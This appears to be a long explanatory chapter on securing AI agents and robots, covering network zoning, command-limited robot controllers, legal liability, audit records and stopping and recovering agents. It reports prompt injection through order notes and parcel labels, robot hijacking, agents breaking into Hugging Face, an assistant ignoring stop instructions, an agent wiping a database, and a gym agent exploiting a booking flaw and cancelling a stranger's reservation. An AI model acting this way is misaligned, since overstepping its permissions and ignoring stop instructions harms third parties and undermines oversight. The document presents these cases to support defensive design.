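An operator can't fix every device, but it can limit which devices can reach one another. Under IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial security, equipment with the same security needs forms a zone, and controlled connections called conduits link the zones. The operator lists its equipment, groups it into zones, assesses the risk to each zone and decides what may pass through each conduit. The standards define four security levels, from protection against accidental misuse to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

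A warehouse could put its software agents in an office zone, the robots and their controllers in a second zone, and the safety-rated controls in a third. A buffer zone between the office and the robots would contain a server that holds orders. The agents could place orders on the server for the robots' controllers to collect, but would have no direct connection to any robot. An intruder in the office network would also have to get past the server to reach the robots.

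Zones control only the connections the operator knows about. An attack from one robot to a nearby one over Bluetooth bypasses the conduit. The operator therefore has to switch off unused radios or count them as connections, including those on robots awaiting repair.

### What CISA and its partners advise

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This advice is voluntary and mainly concerns critical infrastructure such as water treatment and dams, but much of it also applies to factories.

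The agencies tell operators to understand the risks of AI, ask whether they need it, assign responsibility for it, and build in oversight and a way for the system to fail safely. Their firmest technical advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A language model may choose which tote a robot picks up, but it shouldn't decide whether a person is far enough away for the robot to move safely.

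CISA advises limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. An engineer can approve each recommendation from a system that advises when to service a generator, but no one can approve a robot's dozens of motor commands a second. CISA also suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention, which suits robots better. A robot might work by itself until it drops a tote or the floor sensors show it in a different position from the one it reports, and a person would then step in.

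To make operation fail-safe, the operator sets minimum performance levels in advance and returns to conventional automation or manual work if the AI falls below them. In the warehouse, staff might move totes with trolleys until the robot is working again. This requires enough trolleys and people who still know the job, and the agencies warn that relying heavily on AI can erode manual skills.

CISA prefers connections that push data out of the industrial network over ones that give an AI system permanent access to it. Remote access should pass through the existing buffer zone. Buyers should ask suppliers whether a product can run without a continuous internet connection, and insist on being able to disable its AI features.

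The advice only partly fits AI-controlled robots. The agencies expect language models to work mainly in business systems and simpler predictive models to work near the machines, but a vision-language-action model uses language processing to control a robot's motors. The agencies also note that existing AI standards are mostly for office systems, so deployers still have to work out much of the detail.

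### A warehouse robot that takes orders from an agent

Suppose a software agent reads customer orders and tells a wheeled robot which totes to move. A customer could plant an instruction to the agent in the delivery notes. The robot's controller, which is ordinary software outside the AI model, should therefore accept only a short list of commands in a fixed format. A move command contains a tote number, a starting point, a destination and an expiry time, with no space for free text.

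| What the agent requests | What the controller does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Move tote 218 from rack 12 to conveyor 2 | Accepts if there is a matching open order, both places are on the robot's list and the load is within its limit | This is the robot's job |
| Stop | Accepts and brings the robot to a controlled stop | A wheeled robot is normally safe when it stands still |
| Exceed the speed limit | Refuses | The safe distance from people depends on the speed |
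| Turn off a scanner or shrink the area it covers | Refuses | The robot might not stop for a person |
| Restart after an emergency stop | Refuses | Someone on site has to check that nobody is in danger |
| Enter an aisle that staff have closed | Refuses | A technician may be inside |
| Move a single motor directly | Refuses | This would bypass the checks on the robot's path |
| Install software, add a user or change the network settings | Refuses | An intruder could remove the other limits |
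| Send camera images to a new address | Refuses | The images could reveal people and stock |
| Carry out an expired or repeated order | Refuses | An attacker may have copied a genuine command |

The controller rejects any request to exceed the speed limit, so it doesn't need to evaluate the agent's reasons. It rejects a request for full speed even if the agent correctly reports that the building is empty. Anyone who wants to change the limit has to go through the site's safety procedure. Microsoft's network agents are similarly restricted, since they can request a tested playbook but can't change a device themselves.

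These refusals would stop working if an intruder gained full control of the computer that enforces them. Paganini quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could disable the G1's collision detection. Limits on speed and distance therefore belong in the separate safety-rated control, which neither the agent nor the robot's main computer should be able to change.

An attacker who controls the agent can still send orders that look normal. At 60 totes an hour, the robot could misplace 480 in one shift. Checking each order against a warehouse system that the agent can't edit prevents most of these errors. The attacker could also stop the robot repeatedly, so the controller should alert staff after several stops and let them cut off the agent and enter orders by hand.

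As with the invoice agent, testers should try every forbidden command before launch. They should also disconnect the network while the robot is carrying a tote, to check that it finishes the move or stops safely.

### Why a closed site can still be open to attack

A closed site makes some attacks harder, because a stranger can't easily tape a pattern to the wall or hide a loudspeaker behind a rack. Burbano and colleagues argue that a robot can require authenticated instructions only in highly constrained settings, where its operator knows everyone allowed to give them. A factory fits that description much better than a street does.

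Outsiders can still put text in front of the robot through the labels on arriving parcels. Bluetooth signals pass through a fence, so someone in the car park may be within range. Contractors bring in laptops, and a robot may return from a repair shop or a trade fair with altered software.

Disconnecting a robot from the internet doesn't always protect it from hijacking. At GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, a hijacked robot used short-range radio to take over another that was offline, according to OODA Loop's *Single Voice Command Exposes Humanoid Robots to Hijacking and Cascading Attacks*.

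Remote support and cloud links are probably a bigger problem, because an attacker can use them from anywhere. Qu describes a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that, combined with the attack on the robot's agent, could give an intruder control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet, even one behind a fence. But deployers often need these links, because a new robot may get stuck several times an hour and the maker's engineers may be the only people who can find out why.

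For Unitree's robots, Mayoral-Vilches recommends using an isolated Wi-Fi network and turning off Bluetooth, but adds that an owner has to hack the robot to secure it properly. To avoid having to do that, a buyer can ask before the purchase whether site staff can switch off every radio and remote connection. During the trial period, the buyer can turn them all off for one shift and see what stops working. It can then restore only the connections the robot needs, and let the maker's engineers connect only when someone on site opens a session.

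## Settling who is responsible before launch

A robot maker's engineer can remotely change how a robot in another company's building moves. If the robot then hits a technician, the maker, the installer and the site's operator can each blame the others. They should agree on who is responsible before the robot starts work.

Asking who is responsible means asking who may authorise an action, who must watch and intervene, and who pays for harm. For the subscription renewal, a manager with signing authority may authorise the contract, an accounts clerk watches the agent, and the company pays. Watching the agent doesn't give the clerk the power to sign contracts, and clerks don't normally pay for their employer's losses. The company's internal rules determine who has authority, while contracts, liability law and insurance determine who pays.

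### Why responsibility blurs

An invoice agent might combine one company's model, another's harness, a third's connector to the payment service and a consultant's settings. If the agent pays the wrong account, each supplier can plausibly point to a safeguard that another should have added.

Agents make this worse when they delegate. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may start sub-agents or follow long chains of delegation that their operators can't see. The same prompt can also lead to different actions on different days, so an investigator who reruns the task may not see the failure again.

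*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explains how intent gets lost along such a chain using the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. Suppose a clerk tells a planning agent to keep invoice processing running. The planning agent tells a purchasing agent to make sure the signing service doesn't lapse, and the purchasing agent renews it for three years. Each step is a reasonable reading of the instruction before it, but nobody decided that the renewal should last three years.

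The Google DeepMind researchers want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous. For irreversible tasks, they call for stricter "liability firebreaks". A deployer could build one by stopping the chain until a named person accepts the commitment. The Directorate similarly recommends recording each grant of permission and giving it an expiry time.

An action may be logged under the wrong name, for example when an agent uses a clerk's account. Some tools also act outside the part of the system the company monitors.

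The person who approved the action is then easy to blame, even if they had no real chance to judge it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

Overseers also have limited time. Tomašev and colleagues stress the need to find out how many agents one person can reliably oversee. Under the approval policy for the invoice agent, a person spends about 100 minutes a day on 20 reviews. One employee could therefore oversee four such agents in an eight-hour day, with little time for anything else. If a company made that employee responsible for 20 agents, the reviews would take about 33 hours a day, so most would be rushed or skipped.

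### How OpenAI divides the work

OpenAI divides operational duties according to who runs the agent.

| Duty | The company runs the agent | The provider runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Provider | Provider |
| Secure the platform and keep customers' data apart | Company, for its own systems | Mostly the provider |
| Protect stored credentials | Company | Provider, for any it stores or brokers |
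| Decide who may use the agent and what it may access | Company | Company |
| Decide which actions need approval | Company | Company |

Many set-ups combine parts run by the provider with parts run by the company. If a provider's agent reaches the invoice system through a connector on the company's server, the company still has to look after that connector.

The split is sensible, since only the company knows which payments it wants. But a vendor wrote it, and it covers who does the work rather than who pays for losses. A company could configure everything correctly and still lose money because the provider's new model behaves differently from the old one. OpenAI's view that the deployer is responsible for the outcome doesn't settle a claim for compensation either.

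### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's most demanding rules for deployers cover high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only matches invoices to orders usually isn't high-risk.

Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system, and if the system presents a serious risk, suspend it and tell the provider. An employer must tell workers before it uses such a system on them. A deployer that puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's much heavier duties.

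None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring system first sold in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years, although frequent updates would make the exemption hard to keep.

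Deployers do have to take measures to support "AI literacy" among the people who operate their systems, but the amended law doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level. If a company has an untrained clerk approve requests, a short course might satisfy this duty and still leave the clerk unable to judge them.

### Robots and the Machinery Regulation

Robots are covered by different rules in the European Union, where *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The manufacturer must show that a machine is safe before selling it. A company that combines several machines into one production cell is normally the manufacturer of the whole cell, even if it builds the cell for its own use.

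The July amendment removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies in full to products. The Act's technical obligations therefore do not apply to machines, according to EUROGIP, a French organisation for workplace-injury insurance. The European Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. A robot installed in early 2027 will have to meet general machinery requirements, but probably not detailed ones about its AI model.

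It is also unclear which robots the AI requirements will cover. The amended law defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce danger, or one whose failure endangers people or property. A model that steers a robot between racks isn't intended to prevent danger, so it seems to fall outside the first half of the definition, but it may fall within the second because a bad movement could injure someone. Makers have a good reason to keep the safety functions in a separate certified control, because this makes it clearer whether the AI requirements apply.

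### Product liability from 9 December 2026

For injuries, the more important change is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products, because neither of these laws mainly exists to compensate people. The directive explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

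The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. That date matters for Humanoid's first robots at Schaeffler, whose trial phase starts this month. Two identical robots could fall under different liability rules if one entered service on 8 December and the other a day later.

A claim under the directive works like this:

1. The injured person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds.
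2. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same after an obvious malfunction, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.
4. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

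At the second step, a side effect of the AI Act's delay is that a claimant can't rely on a breach of rules that don't yet apply. The third step could matter a lot for a learned policy with billions of parameters, because an injured worker has no realistic way to examine it.

Several companies can be liable for the same injury, including the maker of the product, the maker of a defective component such as software, and anyone who substantially modifies the product and then puts it into service. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as its manufacturer. While makers control the software, they can also be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a necessary security update. If a hacker exploits a defect, the hacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim.

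But the directive has large gaps for companies that use agents. Only natural persons can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. A company whose agent pays a fraudster has no claim under these rules.

The directive also needs national laws to take effect, and most countries were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that three of the 27 member states had finished and 12 had drafts. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. A person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a worker injured in a country without the new law may have to rely on older rules.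 National laws will also differ. Finland won't let makers defend themselves by arguing that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps that defence for most products.

### The United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on liability for AI, so most cases depend on state law about contracts, negligence and defective products. Courts readily treat a robot as a product but have disagreed about whether software on its own is one, which makes a claim against the supplier of a model less predictable.

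An employee injured by a robot normally receives workers' compensation, which pays without proof of fault. In return, most states bar the employee from suing the employer, with exceptions such as deliberate harm. The employee can still sue the robot's maker or installer. American makers therefore have a strong reason to write down which safety measures the employer must maintain, because their defence may be that the employer removed one.

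Since January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that its own conduct didn't cause the harm, or that someone else was at fault.

### What courts have decided so far

In the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said that customers could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

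A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C\$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Still, its reasoning seems hard for a company to argue against if it puts an agent in front of its customers.

Courts have begun to consider suppliers' responsibility too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against applicants. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to its software. This early ruling didn't decide whether any discrimination took place, but it means suppliers can't assume that only their customers will face claims.

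A user's permission may also not be enough. In March 2026, another federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary order against Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped through customers' accounts. The judge found that the browser probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity appealed.

JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). According to ActuIA, the bank has also warned customers that they will bear the losses if they give an agent their credentials. A deployer should therefore check the terms of the agent's supplier and of every service the agent logs in to.

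### Contracts and insurance

Companies can shift some of these costs by contract. A cap limits how much one party must pay the other, and an indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses. Standard terms for business software commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. AI suppliers' indemnities have mostly covered copyright claims, so they generally don't help a company whose agent signs the wrong contract.

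These terms bind only the companies that agree to them. Suppose a robot injures a worker in the EU, and a court awards €600,000 against the robot's maker. Each liable company can owe the full amount, so the worker doesn't have to sue the others. The maker believes a defective model caused half the damage and tries to recover €300,000 from the model's supplier. If their contract caps the claim at €40,000 and the court upholds the cap, the maker bears the other €560,000. The worker's compensation doesn't change, because the directive forbids contract terms that limit it.

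The directive lets a robot maker waive any claim against a small software company that supplied a defective component. Such a waiver may help start-ups find customers, but the robot maker then has to insure the whole risk.

Reed Smith advises companies to settle who supplies safety updates and who provides the evidence needed to defend a claim. A contract for an AI agent should also require the supplier to give notice before the model changes, and should name the person at the supplier who can suspend the service at night.

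Insurance may leave gaps. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The exclusions apply to systems that create content or responses, such as text, images or code. It is unclear whether a model that outputs motor commands fits that description, so a company with robots should get a written answer from its insurer.

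A company's insurance policies might not cover an unwanted contract. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage. Cyber insurance often requires a security breach, but the invoice agent used its own valid credential. Crime insurance usually requires theft or fraud. Some insurers now sell cover for AI errors. The company can describe the subscription renewal to its broker and ask which policy, if any, would pay.

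### An agent signs an unwanted contract

Suppose the invoice agent renews the document-signing service for three years at \$20,000 a year. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. New York has its own statute, and federal law also recognises such contracts if the software's action is legally attributable to the company.

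| Party | What the law mostly settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User: the clerk who set the task | The contract is with the employer, so the clerk doesn't owe the seller | Whether the employer may discipline a clerk who approved a request they couldn't judge |
| Deployer: the company | It can't reject the contract just because software made it | Whether it is bound if the seller should have known that the agent lacked authority |
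| Integrator: the consultant who connected the payment service | It must do what its own contract promised | Whether granting such broad access was negligent |
| Manufacturer: the maker of the agent product | The EU's product liability rules don't cover the loss | Whether the agent fell short of what the maker promised |
| Model provider | Its contract probably caps any claim | Whether an unexpected choice by a model is a fault at all |

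The deployer will probably have to pay for an agent's mistaken purchase unless the seller agrees to cancel it. The deployer's best argument against paying is that the seller knew something was wrong. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld automated cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market price. To assess knowledge, the court looked at what the programmer of the winning party's software had known when writing it. That test suits fixed programs better than a model that chooses its own steps.

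A model law that the United Nations published in 2024 has a more direct test. Under an optional rule, one party can't rely on an automated action if the other couldn't reasonably have expected it and the first knew or should have known that. The rule applies only in countries that adopt it, and even there it may not protect the company, because an ordinary renewal at the usual price wouldn't look suspicious to the seller. The company could improve its position by telling regular suppliers in advance that its agent can't make new commitments, but blocking the payment is more reliable.

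### A robot injures a worker

In the second case, a technician at a factory in the EU is clearing a jam when a wheeled robot restarts and crushes their hand. The robot entered service in 2027, in a country that has put the new directive into law.

| Party | What the law mostly settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User: the technician | Can claim for the injury, though their own fault may reduce the award | Whether reaching in without switching off the power counts as fault if the robot jams 48 times a shift |
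| Deployer: the factory | Must assess the risks and provide safe equipment; workplace insurance often pays first | Whether retraining the robot on site makes the factory its manufacturer |
| Integrator: the company that built the cell | Usually counts as the manufacturer of the whole cell | How to divide the cost with the robot's maker |
| Manufacturer: the robot's maker | Liable without fault for a defective robot, including software under its control | What failure rate makes a learned policy defective |
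| Model provider | Can be liable as the maker of a defective component | How to prove that the model, and not a sensor or setting, caused the restart |

The technician can choose whom to sue and can demand evidence, and so is in a much better position than the company with the unwanted contract. A court may treat an unexpected restart as an obvious malfunction and, if it does, will presume a defect. The companies' later dispute over how much each of them should pay is harder to resolve.

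A factory that substantially modifies a robot can legally become its manufacturer, even if it didn't intend to. A modification is substantial if product safety rules treat it that way. If those rules set no threshold, it is substantial if it increases the danger and changes the robot's purpose, performance or type in a way the maker's risk assessment didn't foresee. Teaching the robot to hand sharp metal parts to people might qualify, but teaching it to lift a slightly different tote probably wouldn't. The factory should get the maker's written view before it retrains the model, because afterwards the maker will have an interest in calling the change substantial.

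### Should deployers or developers carry more?

The best argument for making deployers liable is that they control the task, the access and the safeguards. A company that uses an agent to make payments can hold each payment for a day, for example, while the model's developer may not know the agent makes payments. If developers had to cover every such loss, they might refuse to serve careful companies, or charge them for the mistakes of careless ones.

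Developers are better placed than deployers to fix a weakness that affects all their customers. Suppose a flaw costs each of 10,000 deployers \$1,000 a year on average, and the developer could repair it for \$2 million. The repair would save \$10 million a year, but no single deployer would pay for it. Developers also know more about their models than deployers do, and a small company cannot inspect a model or negotiate the standard terms.

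European politicians disagree along similar lines. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a parliamentary debate in October in which Socialists and Greens called for a new law. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act mostly sets duties and fines, so that reply doesn't address compensation.

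Recent incidents have also weakened the case for leaving all responsibility to deployers. This summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that such incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before any customer has deployed the system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised the idea of a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

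Dividing responsibility according to what each side controls seems fairer than assigning it all to one side. The deployer would be responsible for giving an invoice agent the power to sign contracts, and the developer for a defect that it could have found but its customers couldn't. EU law already comes fairly close to this for injuries. For purely financial losses, a deployer still depends mainly on its contract, so it should assume it will bear most of the loss and set the agent's limits accordingly.

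## Recording, stopping and repairing an agent's work

A company can settle who was responsible for an agent's mistake only if it can find out what the agent did. Suppose a supplier says the invoice agent paid the same bill twice, but the agent's summary lists one failed payment and one successful one. An investigator needs records from outside the agent to find out which version is right.

### What a record must contain

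OpenAI gives a minimum list. A record should identify the person who started the task, the agent and the task itself. It should also contain the policy that applied, any approval or refusal, the tool call and its destination, the result and the lasting effect. Here is an invented record of a payment that the agent reported as failed:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:02:10 |
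| Person who started the task | Accounts clerk, employee 2207 |
| Agent | Invoice agent, running copy 31, with its model version and list of tools |
| Task | Task 90412: pay invoice 7713 |
| Credential | Identifier of the token, but not the token itself |
| Policy decision | Allowed: matches order 5120, under \$5,000, account on file |
| Approval | None required |
| Tool call | Pay \$4,180 to supplier 118, request number 55021 |
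| Result | No answer within 30 seconds, reported as failed |
| Lasting effect | One payment on hold, due to leave at 14:02 on 4 December |

The payment service accepted the request, but its answer never reached the agent. If the agent tries again, the supplier may be paid twice, for a total of \$8,360. Payment services commonly prevent this by treating requests with the same request number as one payment, but that works only if the harness reuses the number when the agent retries. Two entries for invoice 7713 with different request numbers would explain the supplier's complaint.

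No single system can fill in the whole record, so several contribute entries linked by the task number. The gateway that checks the agent's requests can log what the agent attempted and under whose authority, and the harness can often help explain the purpose. Only the payment service can detect whether money is about to leave, so it has to supply the last entry.

The policy decision lets an investigator tell a blocked attempt from a completed one. Three hundred refused payments may point to an attack or a software bug, but they cost the company nothing, unlike a single allowed payment to a thief. The agent must also be unable to edit these records, or an attacker could use it to delete them, as the insider did with the patching agent.

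### Detail and privacy

The invoice agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day, and each call produces a record. Records like the one above are short, but an investigator looking for a planted instruction also needs the text the model read.

Saving every prompt in full is wasteful, because the harness sends the whole list of messages back to the model at each step. If every step adds one message of the same length, ten saved prompts contain 55 messages ($1 + 2 + \dots + 10$) instead of 10. Storing each message once avoids this repetition, but the log still holds a copy of every invoice, e-mail and personal detail the agent opened. The thieves who stole Drift's tokens searched customer records for passwords, and an intruder could search a log in the same way.

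OpenAI recommends keeping references and details of decisions while minimising or redacting sensitive content. For example, the log could hold the invoice number and a fingerprint of the file, which is a short code computed from its contents. If anyone edits the file, its code no longer matches the one in the log. An investigator can therefore confirm that the archived invoice is the one the agent read, without keeping a second copy in the log.

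Investigators can't recover a deleted e-mail from its fingerprint, though, and an attacker may change a web page after the agent has read it. One compromise is to keep the full text for 30 days in a separate store that only investigators can open, and to keep the short records for as long as the company keeps its accounts. If the company discovers an attack after three months, it will know what the agent did but perhaps not why.

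### How many organisations can audit their agents

Many organisations seem to lack such records. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported an October survey in which only 49% of organisations said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. In the same survey, 70% said AI now decided and acted without a person's sign-off in cases where they would have insisted on it a year earlier. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) attributes the figures to a report by the security company Illumio, based on 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets.

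The 70% would include both a company that stopped approving ticket labels and one that stopped approving payments, so these organisations don't necessarily let agents do everything without approval. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another survey, in which 77% hesitated to let AI act without human approval. Both results can be true if companies have given up approval mainly for minor actions.

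The 49% figure depends heavily on the wording of the question. When Illumio asked more loosely about visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, 84% said they had it. But at least 21% of organisations have handed over decisions without being able to audit every action, since 70% have handed over decisions and only 49% can audit every action.

Illumio sells microsegmentation, which divides a network into small parts and limits which systems can reach one another, so it benefits if companies worry about what their agents can reach. Its survey also found that 24% of organisations had seen AI produce or trigger an unauthorised action in the past year. That could be an undercount, since organisations that can't audit every action may have missed some.

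Surveys with other sponsors also found poor records:

- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that 40% of organisations struggle to retrace agents' actions, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*.
- Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) puts the share that can't clearly tell agents' activity from people's at 68%. The alliance is a non-profit.
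- Only 26% of 300 business leaders were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, takes this figure from a February survey by Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection.

The questions differ too much to combine the results, and vendors have a reason to publish alarming ones. Still, most companies probably could not produce the ten-line record above for every action their agents took last month.

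### Why stopping an agent doesn't revoke its access

When something goes wrong, switching off the agent may not end the problem. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations, because a token already issued to another service may remain valid after the agent stops, and work already under way may continue even once the token is no longer valid.

Suppose the invoice agent instructs a mailing service to send statements to 600 suppliers. The service gets its own token, which lets it read supplier records for one hour, and sends ten statements a minute. At 14:10, a clerk notices that the statements contain other suppliers' prices.

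| Time | Event | What continues | Statements sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The mailing service receives its token and starts | Everything | 0 |
| 14:05 | The agent submits 40 payments, which the payment service holds for a day | Everything | 50 |
| 14:10 | Staff stop the agent | The mailing service, whose token is valid until 15:00, and the 40 payments | 100 |
| 14:20 | Staff revoke the agent's credential | The mailing service and the 40 payments | 200 |
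| 14:30 | Staff revoke the mailing service's token | 50 statements it has already prepared, and the 40 payments | 300 |
| 14:35 | The last prepared statement goes out | The 40 payments | 350 |
| 14:05 the next day | The payment service releases the payments, unless someone has cancelled them | Nothing | 350 |

Staff could have prevented 250 of the 350 disclosures by pausing the mailing queue at 14:10, but only if they knew the queue existed. A record that links each task to its effects also helps staff find such queues.

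Revoking the agent's credential at 14:20 didn't affect the mailing service because many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid. Checking with the issuer on every request would close this gap, but it adds a delay and makes requests fail when the issuer is down. Shorter-lived tokens are a simpler fix. If the token had lasted ten minutes and the identity service had stopped renewing it after 14:10, the mailing service would have lost access by 14:20 even if nobody had remembered that service.

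Revoking access without stopping the agent is also risky, because a revoked credential looks to the agent like a failed tool. Yang and colleagues found that some agents turn to more powerful tools after such errors. Staff should therefore stop the agent and revoke its access at the same time where they can. If an attacker has copied the credential and is using it from elsewhere, revoking it is more urgent, because stopping the agent won't stop the attacker.

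Telling an agent to stop is unreliable because the message only adds text to its prompt. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) mentions an AI assistant that kept deleting a Meta executive's e-mails after being told to stop. A proper stop control ends the agent's process from outside the model, ends any sub-agents, and prevents the harness from restarting the job automatically.

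An abrupt stop can leave work half done. The agent may have marked an invoice as paid but not sent the payment, so the supplier gets nothing and the books don't show the error. The harness should list the unfinished steps so that someone can complete or undo each one.

### Stop, contain, recover and learn

OpenAI's response plan has four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Each stage depends on preparation, because an agent can do damage faster than anyone can react. One coding agent reportedly wiped a live database in nine seconds.

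The company needs to decide in advance who may stop the agent, including at night. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome, and the security chief for how quickly someone can stop it. This split is sensible, but the accounts clerk who sees the wrong prices should also be able to stop the agent, because a mistaken stop usually does much less harm than a late one.

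**Contain.** Staff then remove the narrowest capability that is causing harm. In the mailing example, they could stop the agent from mailing statements but let it keep matching invoices, once they have checked that the fault doesn't affect that work. They also need to find out whether other agents use the same connector or instructions. OpenAI would let software take containment steps automatically only if the steps are limited and someone has approved them beforehand. Pausing the mailing queue would qualify, but a person should decide whether to shut down all payments on the last day of the month.

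**Recover.** What the company can restore depends on the effect and on what it set up earlier:

| Effect | Can the company reverse it? | What it must prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted record | Usually | Several backups that the agent can't reach, and practice in restoring them |
| Changed settings or code on a live system | Usually | The previous version, and a rollout that starts with a small share of the system |
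| Payment on hold | Yes | A delay, and someone who checks the list of held payments |
| Payment that has left | Only if the bank or recipient cooperates | A limit on each payment and on the daily total |
| Disclosed data | No | A limit on which records the agent can open, and a check before anything goes out |
| Signed contract | Only if the terms or the seller allow it | Approval before the agent makes a commitment |

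Delays and backups help only if the company notices the problem in time. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. A one-day payment hold is long enough for the average incident but may be too short for slower ones, and a hold that ends on a Sunday may expire before staff can act. The company should therefore count the hold in working days.

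Backups have a similar problem. Suppose a company copies its database every midnight and keeps only the latest copy. If damage occurs at a random time and staff notice it 15 hours later, the latest copy has a 63% chance ($15/24$) of containing it. Keeping a copy for each of the last 30 days solves this, but going back to an old copy also removes legitimate changes made since then. A log of every change lets staff restore the database to the minute before the agent's mistake and then reapply the legitimate changes.

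A staged rollout limits how much there is to repair. An agent updating 10,000 supplier records could change 100 and wait a day for complaints before it continues. This slows the job, but a faulty instruction then damages 1% of the records.

The recorded tool calls make a better test than rerunning the task, which may not reproduce the failure. Testers can send the calls directly to a copy of the payment or mailing service and check that the new rules reject them. The company then adds these calls to its regular tests.

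OpenAI also advises companies to write down what must happen before an agent resumes work, and to hold drills before giving agents broad autonomy. One of its suggested drills is an attempted transfer of sensitive data. In the mailing example, a drill would probably have shown that nobody knew how to pause the queue.

### The gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that an AI assistant had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. Its user, Andrew, who works in the AI industry, had asked it for a place in a morning class. He was using OpenClaw with an Anthropic model.

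The agent first found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months ahead, beyond the gym's limit. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), Andrew then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. Andrew asked it to reverse the change, and Engadget quotes its reply: "bad news — I can't add them back."

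The agent tested the suspected flaw on a real customer, so the test itself was harmful. A security researcher would have tested it on their own account or a copy of the system.

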